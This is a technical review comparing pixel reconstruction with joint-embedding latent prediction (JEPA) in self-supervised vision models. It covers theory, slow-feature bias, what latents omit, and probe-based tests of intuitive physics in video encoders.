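The columns of Pₖ are the right singular vectors of C(C + Σ)^(−1/2) with the k largest singular values. The columns of Qₖ are the eigenvectors of S^(−1/2) G S^(−1/2) with the k largest eigenvalues. T can be any invertible matrix and U any orthogonal matrix, so the solution determines which information the latent contains but not how that information is divided among the slots.

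The formulas are easier to read when the data and the augmentations vary along the same directions. Each direction then gets a score, and the encoder keeps the k directions with the highest scores. For a direction with variance c, to which augmentation adds variance s, the scores are

reconstruction score = c / √(c + s)

joint-embedding score = c / (c + s)

The square of the reconstruction score is the variance in the original that the augmented view explains, the same quantity that decided between texture and position when the model predicted pixels. The joint-embedding score is the correlation between two views. Multiplying both c and s by 100 raises the reconstruction score tenfold but leaves the joint-embedding score unchanged. The joint-embedding model learns what is irrelevant only from the augmentations. Without them, s is zero and every direction has a score of 1, so the model has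 no basis for discarding any direction.

Van Assel and colleagues then assume that some directions hold only important features and the rest hold only irrelevant ones. The designer uses an ordinary augmentation and adds artificial noise that imitates the irrelevant features, with α² times their variance. Given unlimited data, each method learns the same encoder as it would from clean data only if, for every irrelevant feature,

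reconstruction: α² > v/η² − t/v − 1

joint embedding: α² > (1 − δ)/δ − t/v

Here v is the variance of the irrelevant feature, and t is the variance that the ordinary augmentation already adds to it. Among the important features, η is the lowest reconstruction score and δ is the lowest joint-embedding score. The requirement for reconstruction grows in proportion to v, while the requirement for joint embedding is at most (1 − δ)/δ.

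Suppose there is one important feature with a variance of 1, and an ordinary augmentation adds a variance of 0.25 to it and nothing to the irrelevant feature. Both η² and δ are then 0.8. Joint embedding needs imitation noise with more than a quarter of the irrelevant feature's variance, whether that variance is 16 or 0.5. Reconstruction needs imitation noise with more than nineteen times the irrelevant feature's variance when that variance is 16, and none when it is 0.5.

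Reconstruction is therefore preferable when irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding when they are strong. The boundary is at v = η²/δ. If there is only one important feature, this is that feature's variance. More data doesn't remove either requirement, but supervised learning can average out irrelevant variation with enough labelled examples, whatever the augmentation.

These conditions hold only for linear models, and they assume that directions divide cleanly into important and irrelevant ones, which is a strong assumption. To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Van Assel and colleagues compared a masked autoencoder, BYOL, and DINO, a relative of BYOL that also learns from a slowly updated copy of itself. They corrupted ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity and measured linear-probe accuracy.

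| Method | Pixelation, mildest to worst | Gaussian noise, mildest to worst | Zoom blur, mildest to worst | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7% to 60.2% | 67.6% to 59.0% | 69.4% to 64.9% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7% to 58.7% | 67.2% to 56.4% | 70.1% to 63.8% | 12.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 64.9% to 46.8% | 61.6% to 44.8% | 64.1% to 51.3% | 25.1% |

Under every corruption, the masked autoencoder lost about twice as much as the others or more, which fits the theory for strong irrelevant features. The Gaussian noise results are the most relevant, since pixelation and blur mostly remove information instead of adding irrelevant variation. The models also differed in more than their loss. BYOL used a different type of network from the other two, and some of BYOL's and DINO's robustness may come from training on distorted photographs.

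### A bias that grows with depth

Joint-embedding theory of this kind describes the best possible encoder but not how training reaches it. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies how training proceeds in networks closer to I-JEPA, with a predictor and a stopped gradient. The encoder is a stack of L linear layers, which can compute only what a single linear layer can but learns differently.

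They describe each feature by two numbers. The covariance λ measures how strongly the feature in the input varies together with the same feature in the target. The regression coefficient ρ is λ divided by the feature's variance in the input, and it falls when the input is noisy. If w is the strength with which the encoder represents a feature, then under idealised starting conditions

JEPA: dw/dt = λ w^(3 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ) w³

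masked autoencoder: dw/dt = λ w^(2 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ) w³

The equations differ in one exponent. In each, growth stops when the two terms balance, at w = ρ^L for the JEPA and at w = ρ^(L/(L+1)) for the masked autoencoder.

In the three-feature example, ρ equals the correlation, which is 0.9 for position and 0.5 for texture. With five layers, the JEPA ends with a strength of 0.59 for position and 0.03 for texture, a ratio of about 19 to 1. The masked autoencoder ends with 0.92 and 0.56. With a single layer, the JEPA's strengths would be 0.9 and 0.5, so most of the difference comes from depth. The texture is still faintly present in the deep JEPA, and a linear probe could recover it with a large weight, provided nothing else in the latent obscured it.

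The two objectives differed most visibly in the order in which they learned features. Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer networks on artificial data in which features with a higher covariance had a lower regression coefficient. The masked autoencoder learned the features from highest covariance to lowest, and the JEPA learned them in the opposite order. With limited training, the two could learn almost entirely different features.

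The equations support a weaker conclusion than the simulation. When the initial weights are very small, the time either network takes to learn a feature depends mainly on λ. For the JEPA, ρ also affects this time, through a correction that grows with depth. In the example, texture has five times the covariance of position (4.5 against 0.9), so a JEPA could well learn texture first but eventually represent position far more strongly.

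Littwin and colleagues also applied the theory to a simple model of video, in which fixed images vary in brightness over time and noise is added to each. Extra noise on an image lowers its ρ but does not change its λ, so it slows the JEPA's learning of that image but hardly affects the masked autoencoder's. The theory assumes linear networks and data whose features stay separate both within a frame and between frames. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to depart substantially from the assumption about features. The simulations gave similar results from ordinary random starting weights. Littwin and colleagues add that the same bias may leave JEPAs vulnerable to slow or spurious features.

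### The noisy-TV tests

Two papers from 2026 tested these ideas on nearly the same artificial system and drew different conclusions. The system is named after the noisy-TV thought experiment, in which an agent that seeks out surprises gets stuck watching static. Each observation is 20 numbers that mix a four-number signal, which rotates steadily, with a four-number distractor, which drifts at random. The latent has four dimensions, enough for the signal or the distractor but not both.

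*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) compared five linear models on this system. A variational autoencoder (VAE) rebuilds the current observation while keeping its latents close to a standard Gaussian, and a second model predicts the next observation directly. The other three predict latents: an ordinary JEPA; the paper's own VJEPA, which predicts a distribution over the next latent; and BJEPA, which combines that prediction with a separate model of the task. VJEPA shares only its general design with Meta's V-JEPA. Each model's score is the R² of a linear probe predicting the signal on new data.

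| Model | No distractor | Distractor scale 4 | Distractor scale 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Next-observation prediction | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| JEPA | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VJEPA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| BJEPA | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Predicting the next observation worked only slightly better than rebuilding the current one. This makes sense because the distractor is predictable. Each of its values is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random step, so it behaves more like the texture in the three-feature example than like the noise.

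Huang compares reconstruction to PCA and latent prediction to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. The comparison is apt, but Huang's conclusion that VJEPA will ignore noise of any size is too strong. The latent-prediction models did well because the signal, which rotates with little disturbance, is even more predictable than the distractor. At the largest scale, the JEPA's latent still contained some of the distractor, with an R² of 0.18. The JEPA also did worse with no distractor than with a moderate one, and its score fell to 0.84 at scale 3.

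Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, first ran a similar comparison and found an even larger gap. As the distractor grew, the VAE's score fell almost to zero while the JEPA's stayed high. They suspected that the comparison was unfair because the JEPA trained on pairs of successive observations and the VAE on single ones. Training the VAE to predict the next observation as well raised its score, but only to between 10% and 20%. Untrained random projections did better than either version of the VAE, because reconstruction was steering the latent away from the signal.

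The top four PCA components recovered the signal about as well as the VAE did. With a strong distractor, components five to eight contained the signal and recovered it better than the JEPA did. A linear autoencoder with eight slots would therefore have kept both signal and distractor, just as one with three slots keeps the position in the three-feature example. Much of the apparent failure of reconstruction came from the latent being too small. However, PCA doesn't identify which components contain the signal, so something else has to.

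Potapov and colleagues added a trainable gate to do this. Their gated autoencoder rebuilds the observation from all of a larger latent, and the gate selects four slots to pass to a predictor. They fix the length of the weight vector behind each slot so that the encoder can't lower the prediction error by shrinking its output. On this system the gated model was stable at almost every noise level and matched or beat the JEPA.

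The gate had trouble when there was no distractor, because a slot that is always zero is perfectly predictable. Fixing the length of the weights stops artificial shrinkage but doesn't whiten the latent, so features that are already small have an advantage. In the three-feature example, the prediction errors would be 0.19 for position, 6.75 for texture, 16 for noise and zero for a constant feature.

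The gated model is a good argument against discarding decoders but a weaker one for choosing features by pixel error, since the gate selects them by how well the latents can be predicted. The model also has the advantage of being given the number of slots the signal takes up, which is four. Potapov and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with nonlinear networks or realistic images. They object to treating reconstruction as harmful regardless of the latent's size and the rest of the design, but they don't conclude that it is better in general.

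Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, compared latent and input prediction on a simulated task in which a planner pushes a point towards a goal. The model's input mixes the point's position and velocity with nonlinear nuisance features and random noise. They trained the same predictive network to forecast either the future latent or the future input. The two versions performed about equally well on short, easy tasks. Latent prediction outperformed input prediction as the noise grew and the goal took more steps to reach, and its lead was largest on tasks that needed about 25 planning steps.

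## What latent prediction leaves out

Unpredictable features can be vital, so latent prediction can drop important information as well as details that don't matter, such as the leaves and camera noise in the earlier examples. It can also keep predictable features that are useless.

Suppose each clip in the three-feature example shows a ball in front of a different brick wall. The wall stays fixed within each clip, so its correlation from one frame to the next is 1. A whitened latent that stores the wall has a prediction error of 0, compared with 0.19 for one that stores the ball's position, so the latent stores the wall instead of the ball. Adding slots may not help, because each brick is another feature with a correlation of 1. A pixel loss also rewards storing the wall, but only in proportion to how much each detail changes the pixels. Once the latent describes the main differences between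 walls, storing the ball's position reduces the pixel loss more than storing another brick does.

### Dots on a fixed background

Sobal and colleagues showed in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) that an encoder can reach the minimum of VICReg's loss while ignoring everything that moves. The encoder copies some pixels of a random background that stays fixed within each clip, and the predictor outputs its input unchanged. The prediction error is zero because the background doesn't change. The variance penalty is zero because backgrounds differ between clips, and the covariance penalty is zero because the pixels are independent. A contrastive loss with enough negatives from other clips has the same weakness.

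This shows only that training could reach that solution. If an object moves according to known actions, a latent that tracks it can also have almost no prediction error. To find out which solution training reaches, Sobal and colleagues generated clips of a dot moving around a square and gave the predictor the dot's movements as actions. They trained one JEPA with VICReg's penalties, another with SimCLR's contrastive loss, and a third model that reconstructed pixels. They then used a linear probe to estimate the dot's position from latents that the predictor had rolled forward from the first frame.

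All the methods located the dot when the background was blank or changed every frame. When the background stayed fixed within each clip, both JEPAs lost the dot, even though Sobal and colleagues tried 100 settings for each type and level of noise. The reconstruction model still performed well with background noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

In another test, each clip contained three dots in separate colour channels. One moved according to the actions that the predictor received, one moved according to unknown actions, and one stayed still. The table gives the root-mean-square error in locating each dot, in a square with sides of length 1.

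| Method | Known actions | Unknown actions | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Predicting the action from two latents | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Training on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

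Sobal and colleagues conclude that the JEPAs kept only the stationary dot, while reconstruction also kept the dot with known actions. VICReg's errors support this, since even an untrained network did better than VICReg on the dot with known actions. SimCLR's errors are harder to interpret because its 0.193 for the dot with unknown actions is close to the 0.180 of a network trained on the true positions. Its latent may have recorded where both moving dots started without following the actions.

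The latents in these tests had 512 numbers, far more than the six coordinates of three dots, so having too few numbers can't explain this result as it did the autoencoder's failures. However, a network can compute hundreds of uncorrelated functions of one dot's position, and if the dot is stationary, they all stay constant through the clip. A single dot may have filled the latent this way.

### A ball that disappears during training

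In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in a simplified version of the video game Pong. They tested LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA that predicts the next frame's latent from recent latents and actions and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. They compared it with SMWM, which adds a loss for predicting the agent's action, and with their own MotionJEPA, which adds a loss for predicting what changed between frames. They then used large nonlinear probes to recover the ball, the bats and the score. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

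| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SMWM | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

In Pong, LeWM with default settings kept the slowly changing score but lost everything a player would look at. The untrained encoder's latent contained the ball, so training must have removed it. Karmann and colleagues saw this happen in a second game, in which a dinosaur jumps over cactuses. The probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000. This change was not visible in the training loss. Tuning LeWM recovered most of the information in Pong but not in a golf game, where the error for the golf ball was still 0.91.

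All three games are deterministic, and LeWM's predictor received the actions and a few recent frames, so the ball in Pong was predictable in principle. The latents probably captured the score better than the ball because the score is easier to predict. The predictor can copy the score forward most of the time, but it has to learn motion and bounces to predict the ball.

The bias also harms planning. Karmann and colleagues added a wood-grain background to four standard robot-control tasks, changing it between episodes but not within them. LeWM's average success rate over 25 steps was 20%, compared with 82% for MotionJEPA. On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWM succeeded 4% of the time.

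Real video has the same problem when its scenes vary. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWM on DROID, a collection of robot videos whose rooms, lighting and objects change between episodes. The encoder kept information about the scene and discarded the robot, and plans made with the model were no better than leaving the arm still. Differences between episodes accounted for 75% of the variance in the latents, compared with 28% in a simulation whose scene barely varies. The variety gives the encoder more detail to store that stays fixed within each episode, although a varied dataset would normally be an advantage.

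### Judging features as a set

The explanations so far are based on how well each feature predicts its own future. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that this is incomplete because one feature can help predict another. A traffic light may change at random, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. If the latent describes the cyclist but omits the light's colour, the cyclist's next move is harder to predict.

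They therefore rate whole sets of features. Let X be the current observation, Y(S) the current values of the features in a set S, and Y′(S) their values at the next step. An ideally trained JEPA selects

S* = argmax I(Y(S); Y′(S))

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This is the set whose present reveals most about its own future, which Levy and colleagues call the *predictive closure*. The comparison covers only sets whose total information content, or entropy, matches what the regulariser imposes on the latent. Because that total is fixed, maximising the mutual information is the same as minimising

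H(Y′(S) | X) + I(X; Y′(S) | Y(S))

The first term, the *aleatoric uncertainty*, is the uncertainty that remains about the set's next values when the whole current observation is known. The second, the *predictive leakage*, is the information the observation contains about those values beyond what the set contains. Adding the traffic light raises the first term because its next colour is random, but lowers the second if the cyclist is in the set. A leaf whose motion predicts nothing else adds only to the first term. A fixed background adds nothing to either term, which is why it is so hard to displace.

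The derivation assumes that the regulariser fixes the latent's distribution exactly and that prediction errors follow a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Without the second assumption, minimising the loss only maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. The theory also describes ideal training, so it is little help in explaining features that are predictable but hard to learn, as the ball in Pong seems to be.

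To test the theory, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs with a latent of only three numbers on sequences of small collages. In the first experiment, each frame contained two photographs and a light that was randomly green or red. One photograph was replaced at every step. With probability q the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. At q = 0, the light gave no information about the next frame's photographs. At q = 0.5, it identified the outgoing photograph 75% of the time, which gave about 0.19 bits of information, and at q = 1 it gave a full bit. The light's next colour was always unpredictable. As q increased, a probe recovered the light's colour from the latent more accurately, which the theory predicts but a feature-by-feature ranking does not. Stronger regularisation weakened the effect.

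The second experiment used two pairs of photographs, A/B and C/D. Each photograph could be copied into its partner's position in the next frame. Levy and colleagues kept the copying probabilities for A/B at 100% and 60%. For C/D, they kept the probability of copying D to C at 90% and raised the probability of copying C to D from 60% to 100%. In all three training runs, the latent represented A/B better at the lowest setting and C/D better at the highest, although nothing about A/B had changed. A latent can therefore lose a feature because an unrelated part of the scene has become more predictable.

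A set can also be too large to fit. Levy and colleagues kept the A/B pair and enlarged the competing group from two photographs to 16 without lowering the group's average copying probability. Probe accuracy for the group fell with each increase, and at 16 photographs the A/B pair was better represented than the group in all three runs. With weaker regularisation, this reversal occurred in only one of three runs. The photographs' size and layout changed with their number, so part of the decline may have occurred because the images were harder to process.

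According to the theory, the latent could encode the current position of the pedestrian at the kerb, even if whether the pedestrian will step out is unpredictable, because that position helps predict what nearby cars will do. A cue that affects only what the agent should do doesn't help with prediction, so the theory gives no similar reason to expect the latent to encode it.

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this case using frames with a predictable moving pattern and a small corner patch that was randomly bright or dark. The agent earned a reward if its action matched the patch. A linear probe identified the patch's state 51% of the time from a JEPA's latent, where guessing would give 50%, and 100% of the time from an autoencoder's. Increasing the JEPA's latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only to 56%.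 Training the JEPA to also predict the reward raised it to 100%, and labelling 5% of the transitions with rewards was enough.

Unpredictability may not be the whole explanation. In another version, the agent's actions controlled the patch, so a predictor that received the actions could have predicted it. The JEPA still dropped it, with a probe accuracy of 51%. As in Pong, the model may have learned an easier pattern instead of a feature that was predictable in principle. Pendharkar's images were tiny and synthetic, and the experiments don't show how often such cues occur in natural video.

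### Velocity and single frames

A still frame of the rolling ball contains its position but not its direction of travel. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that this limits any world model whose latent describes one frame at a time. If a frame depends only on the positions of objects, so does its latent, and no encoder can add their velocities. LeWM's predictor receives three frames, but its target is the latent of a single frame.

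They tested LeWM's published models on four benchmarks. Linear probes recovered position with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, but every velocity probe scored about zero, even when given two or three successive latents. The proof doesn't explain why the extra latents didn't help, since two positions are enough to calculate an average velocity. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own LeWM on Push-T and found that the difference between two successive latents predicted how far the agent had moved, with a correlation of 0.95. The two groups may have measured different things, one the simulator's speed at an instant and the other the distance covered between frames. The proof for single frames holds in either case, but the claim that a short run of LeWM latents lacks velocity looks doubtful.

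In a second test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues started pairs of simulations from identical frames with opposite velocities. A model that saw only the current frame received the same input for both, so its two forecasts never separated. A version that received three frames did separate them. Its forecasts diverged almost as much as the real trajectories for a freely moving ball, slightly more than the real ones for a pendulum, and only 21% as much for a pole balanced on a cart. A predictor that sees several frames can thus make up for some of the information each latent lacks. Planning toward a single goal image is also ambiguous, because the image doesn't show whether the ball should stop at the goal or roll through it.

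TI-JEPA adds a second part to the latent, computed from the differences between successive frames' latents, and predicts both parts. In tasks that required stopping at a goal, its final distance to the goal was 23% to 64% shorter than the single-frame model's when the planner could correct itself along the way. It showed no such benefit in planning on Push-T.

This limitation comes mainly from encoding one frame at a time, not from the choice between pixels and latents. An autoencoder that encodes single frames has it too, and a JEPA that encodes several frames together, as V-JEPA does, can avoid it.

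### Adding other objectives

A common remedy for slow-feature bias is *inverse dynamics*, in which a small network infers the agent's action from the latents before and after it. If the latents don't capture what the action changed, the network can't infer the action well and its loss rises. On DROID, adding this loss turned LeWM from a complete failure into what Zhang, Terver and colleagues call a strong baseline.

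Inverse dynamics is biased towards what the agent controls. In the three-dot test, it located the dot with known actions to within 0.035 but did no better than an untrained network on the stationary one. In Pong, SMWM retained the bats but lost the ball and the score. Pendharkar's random cue was also lost when the actions in the training data were random. It was retained when the actions usually matched the cue, because inferring the action then meant inferring the cue. The method also needs recorded actions, which most video lacks.

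Delta-JEPA refines the idea by giving the action decoder only the difference between two latents. A decoder that receives both latents in full might find traces of the action in the second one without using what changed. The loss is

loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ‖D(z′ − z) − a‖²

where z and z′ are the latents before and after the action a, ẑ′ is the predicted latent, D is the decoder, and λ is usually 10. (The full system decodes five actions at a time from a longer interval.) There is no SIGReg or other constraint on the distribution of latents. If the encoder collapsed, every difference would be zero and D couldn't tell the actions apart.

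On Push-T, Delta-JEPA's planner succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 85% for LeWM and 76% for a version of Delta-JEPA whose decoder received both latents in full. The next table shows the correlation between a probe's estimate and the true value on four tasks: Two-Room, in which an agent moves through a doorway; Push-T; Reacher, which uses a jointed arm; and Cube, in which a gripper moves a cube.

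| Quantity | LeWM, linear probe | Delta-JEPA, linear probe | LeWM, nonlinear probe | Delta-JEPA, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: agent's position | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Push-T: agent's position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Push-T: block's position | 0.979 | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Reacher: fingertip's position | 0.869 | 0.777 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Cube: gripper's position | 0.739 | 0.997 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
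| Cube: cube's position | 0.765 | 0.983 | 0.885 | 0.997 |
| Cube: cube's rotation | −0.294 | 0.241 | −0.076 | 0.232 |

Among the positions, those of the gripper and the cube it carries improved most. The block in Push-T moves only when the agent touches it, and its position became harder for a linear probe to recover, though a nonlinear probe still recovered it almost perfectly. The fingertip in Reacher doesn't fit this pattern, since the agent controls it directly but the linear probe still did worse. Subtracting one latent from the other cancels anything that stays fixed, so the action loss doesn't reward the encoder for recording a wall or a stationary obstacle.

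MotionJEPA needs no actions. It subtracts one frame from the next, encodes the difference, and trains a small network to predict that encoding from the two frames' latents. The encoder then has to record whatever changed, whether or not the agent caused it. With one group of settings, it kept every feature in all three games, and no probe error exceeded 0.1. Karmann and colleagues tested it on games and robot tasks, but not on a scene such as a windy hedge, where most of the difference between two frames is leaf motion. In such a scene, this loss could bring back the detail that latent prediction was meant to discard.

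Reconstruction can be added back as an extra loss on selected content. In their two-pair experiment, Levy and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild a coarse version of photograph C from the latent. When this loss had a large enough weight, D became almost as easy to recover as C, although D was never a target. A and B became harder to recover. This fits predictive closure, since C and D help predict each other. A designer could therefore preserve a feature that is hard to specify by reconstructing a related one. The result comes from one training run per setting, and the designer still has to know which content matters.

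A model can also keep details in some latents while discarding them in others. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, each with its own latent space and each predicting further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged walker, the lowest level kept both the walker's position and the pose of its legs. The upper levels kept the position but lost the pose, which made them better for planning a route. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The levels separated fast and slow features only when their speeds differed by more than a factor of about two. On DROID, the system still needed inverse dynamics to keep any information about the robot in the latent at all.

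### What a probe can't recover

These omissions matter for oversight because a probe has access only to the latent. If the latent is the same wherever the ball is, no probe can locate the ball, however large the probe or its training set. Nor can a decoder fitted afterwards or a safety monitor that reads the latent. A planner that uses the latent lacks the same information, so a car could plan a path through a pedestrian while its monitor reported nothing wrong. To catch this error, the monitor would need its own access to the camera images.

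Showing that information is missing from a latent is harder than showing that it is present, because a failed probe may just be too weak. The linear probes in the dot experiments can't rule out that the JEPAs stored the moving dots in a form that a linear probe can't read. Karmann and colleagues used large nonlinear probes for this reason, and Pendharkar backed up the linear probe with a separate estimate of mutual information, which was close to zero. Good evidence that information is missing can be useful in itself, because a planner that receives only the latent can't use information the latent lacks.

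The training loss doesn't show what a latent omits, and good task performance may not either. Delta-JEPA's planner moved the cube to its target 79% of the time, although neither probe could recover much about the cube's rotation. PLDM, an earlier JEPA that combines inverse dynamics with VICReg's penalties, succeeded only 57% of the time, yet a nonlinear probe recovered the rotation from its latent with a correlation of 0.90. The task requires only the right position, so the success rate doesn't measure whether the latent encodes rotation. Someone who later used Delta-JEPA's latent for a task that depends on rotation would discover the omission only by probing for it.

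## Which physical facts can be read out of each kind of network

The claim that a video model has learned how fast a ball is rolling can mean three things. The speed may be *present* in the latent, so that some function of the latent, however complicated, recovers it. It may be *accessible*, so that a simple probe recovers it. Or the model may *use* it, so that its forecast of the ball's position changes with the speed as it should. Neither accessibility nor use implies the other. Tests of physical knowledge differ in which of the three they measure, which is partly why they rank pixel reconstruction and latent prediction differently.

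### Linear, MLP and attentive probes

For a short clip, a video encoder such as V-JEPA's outputs more than a thousand vectors, one for each image patch at each time step. A linear probe usually works on the average of these vectors. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network that takes the same average, but its hidden layers let it recover quantities that depend nonlinearly on the averaged values. An *attentive probe* takes all the vectors separately and learns which to combine. It can compare the patch where a ball was early in the clip with the patch where it should be later, which averaging makes difficult.

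The more computation a probe can do itself, the less its success shows about the encoder. Researchers therefore rerun probes under conditions where they should fail. Shuffling a clip's frames keeps every object in view but destroys its motion, and repeating one frame throughout removes all change. If the score doesn't drop, the probe wasn't relying on motion. Researchers can also train the probe on randomly assigned labels. A high score would mean the probe can pass the test without learning any link between the videos and the answers.

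### Impossible events and prediction error

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested models without a probe. They adapted a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at an event that seems impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. In place of looking time they used the model's own prediction error, which they call surprise:

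surprise = ‖P(E(past frames)) − Ē(whole clip)‖

The distance is computed only over the latents of the future frames. Each test pairs a possible video with an impossible one that is otherwise nearly identical. The model gets the pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video. Random guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA, trained only on ordinary videos, scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes; 66% on GRASP, a simulated set that covers more kinds of violation; and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder for video that predicts normalised pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. Garrido and colleagues conclude that prediction in a learned latent space is enough for a network to acquire some intuitive physics, but add that their results don't rule out pixel prediction doing the same.

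These scores are close to the best each model could achieve, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames separately for each model and property to maximise the score. V-JEPA's surprise also differed little between impossible and possible videos, averaging about 0.57 and 0.56 for object permanence, so the test works only because the paired videos match so closely. A smaller V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on GRASP's tests of colour constancy, solidity and collisions.

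V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 had also learned from different videos, and Garrido and colleagues' experiments show that changing the data without changing the objective could erase most of V-JEPA's lead. V-JEPA scored close to chance on IntPhys after training only on Something-Something-v2, whose short clips show people moving objects, but 128 hours of instructional video were enough for it to score more than 70% on every property.

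*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of test to Cosmos-Predict1, which forecasts video in the latent space of an autoencoder. Cosmos scored 85.4% on IntPhys, compared with 98.3% for V-JEPA and 59.4% for VideoMAEv2. Its autoencoder was trained to reconstruct pixels, but its forecast error is measured as a distance between latents. Part of V-JEPA's advantage over VideoMAEv2 may therefore come from measuring error in latent space rather than from how its encoder was trained.

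That advantage disappeared on IntPhys 2, a benchmark introduced by Bordes and colleagues that has realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both scored 53.75%. V-JEPA 2, a later model trained on more video, reached 57.5%, and people scored 96.4%.

Prediction error can also rise for reasons unrelated to physics. A ball that jumps across the screen violates continuity, but its motion is also unusual. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate these explanations by transforming the benchmark videos. A mirror image of a scene obeys the same physics, while an upside-down or time-reversed version often doesn't, and all three keep the statistics of motion. On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error rose for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the mirrored ones,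 as expected if the model had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, it rose for the mirrored videos instead, which knowledge of physics can't explain.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that impossible events in simulated scenes could produce lower prediction errors than possible ones. In other clips, freezing the video on one frame could raise the error, and changing the colours throughout could lower it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), which maps the error patch by patch, suggests one cause. In an example from IntPhys, three models, including a V-JEPA 2, had larger errors for the possible event, perhaps because an object moved only in the possible video, and a moving object is harder to predict than an empty floor even when it moves correctly.

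### Trained probes on possible and impossible videos

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues froze several versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE, along with the latent diffusion generator LTX-Video. They then used labelled examples to train probes to classify clips as possible or impossible.

One test used 4,943 minimal video pairs, in which two similar clips need opposite labels. A probe gets credit only if it labels both clips correctly. Independent guesses would do this 25% of the time. The other test used IntPhys 2, where each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A probe gets credit only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random ratings would do this for one scene in six. The table gives the percentage correct at each model's best layer, averaged over three runs.

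| Model | Pairs, linear | Pairs, MLP | Pairs, attentive | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, MLP | IntPhys 2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 |
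| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 |

On the minimal pairs, attentive probes scored 95.0% on V-JEPA, 91.9% on VideoMAE and 83.0% on LTX-Video. The gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAE was much wider with MLP probes. The simplest interpretation is that both encoders keep the relevant information, but V-JEPA keeps it in a more accessible form. However, linear probes did best on LTX-Video, which complicates this interpretation.

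VideoMAE had the highest score on IntPhys 2, 73.9%, but the test set has only 51 scenes, so one scene changes a score by about two percentage points. V-JEPA 2's score also varied widely across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. In the single run that Punzo and colleagues used for their controls, V-JEPA 2 scored 78.4% and VideoMAE 76.5%, a difference of one scene. The probes were trained on only 604 clips, which may be why an MLP sometimes did worse than a linear probe.

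The table uses the largest version of each model. Punzo and colleagues also compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE using the standard ViT-L encoder, which has about 300 million parameters. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found few significant differences between the families. The main exceptions were a difference between V-JEPA and VideoMAE on the minimal pairs and the low scores of the smaller LTX-Video model. The training data still differed, so even these gaps may not come from the objective.

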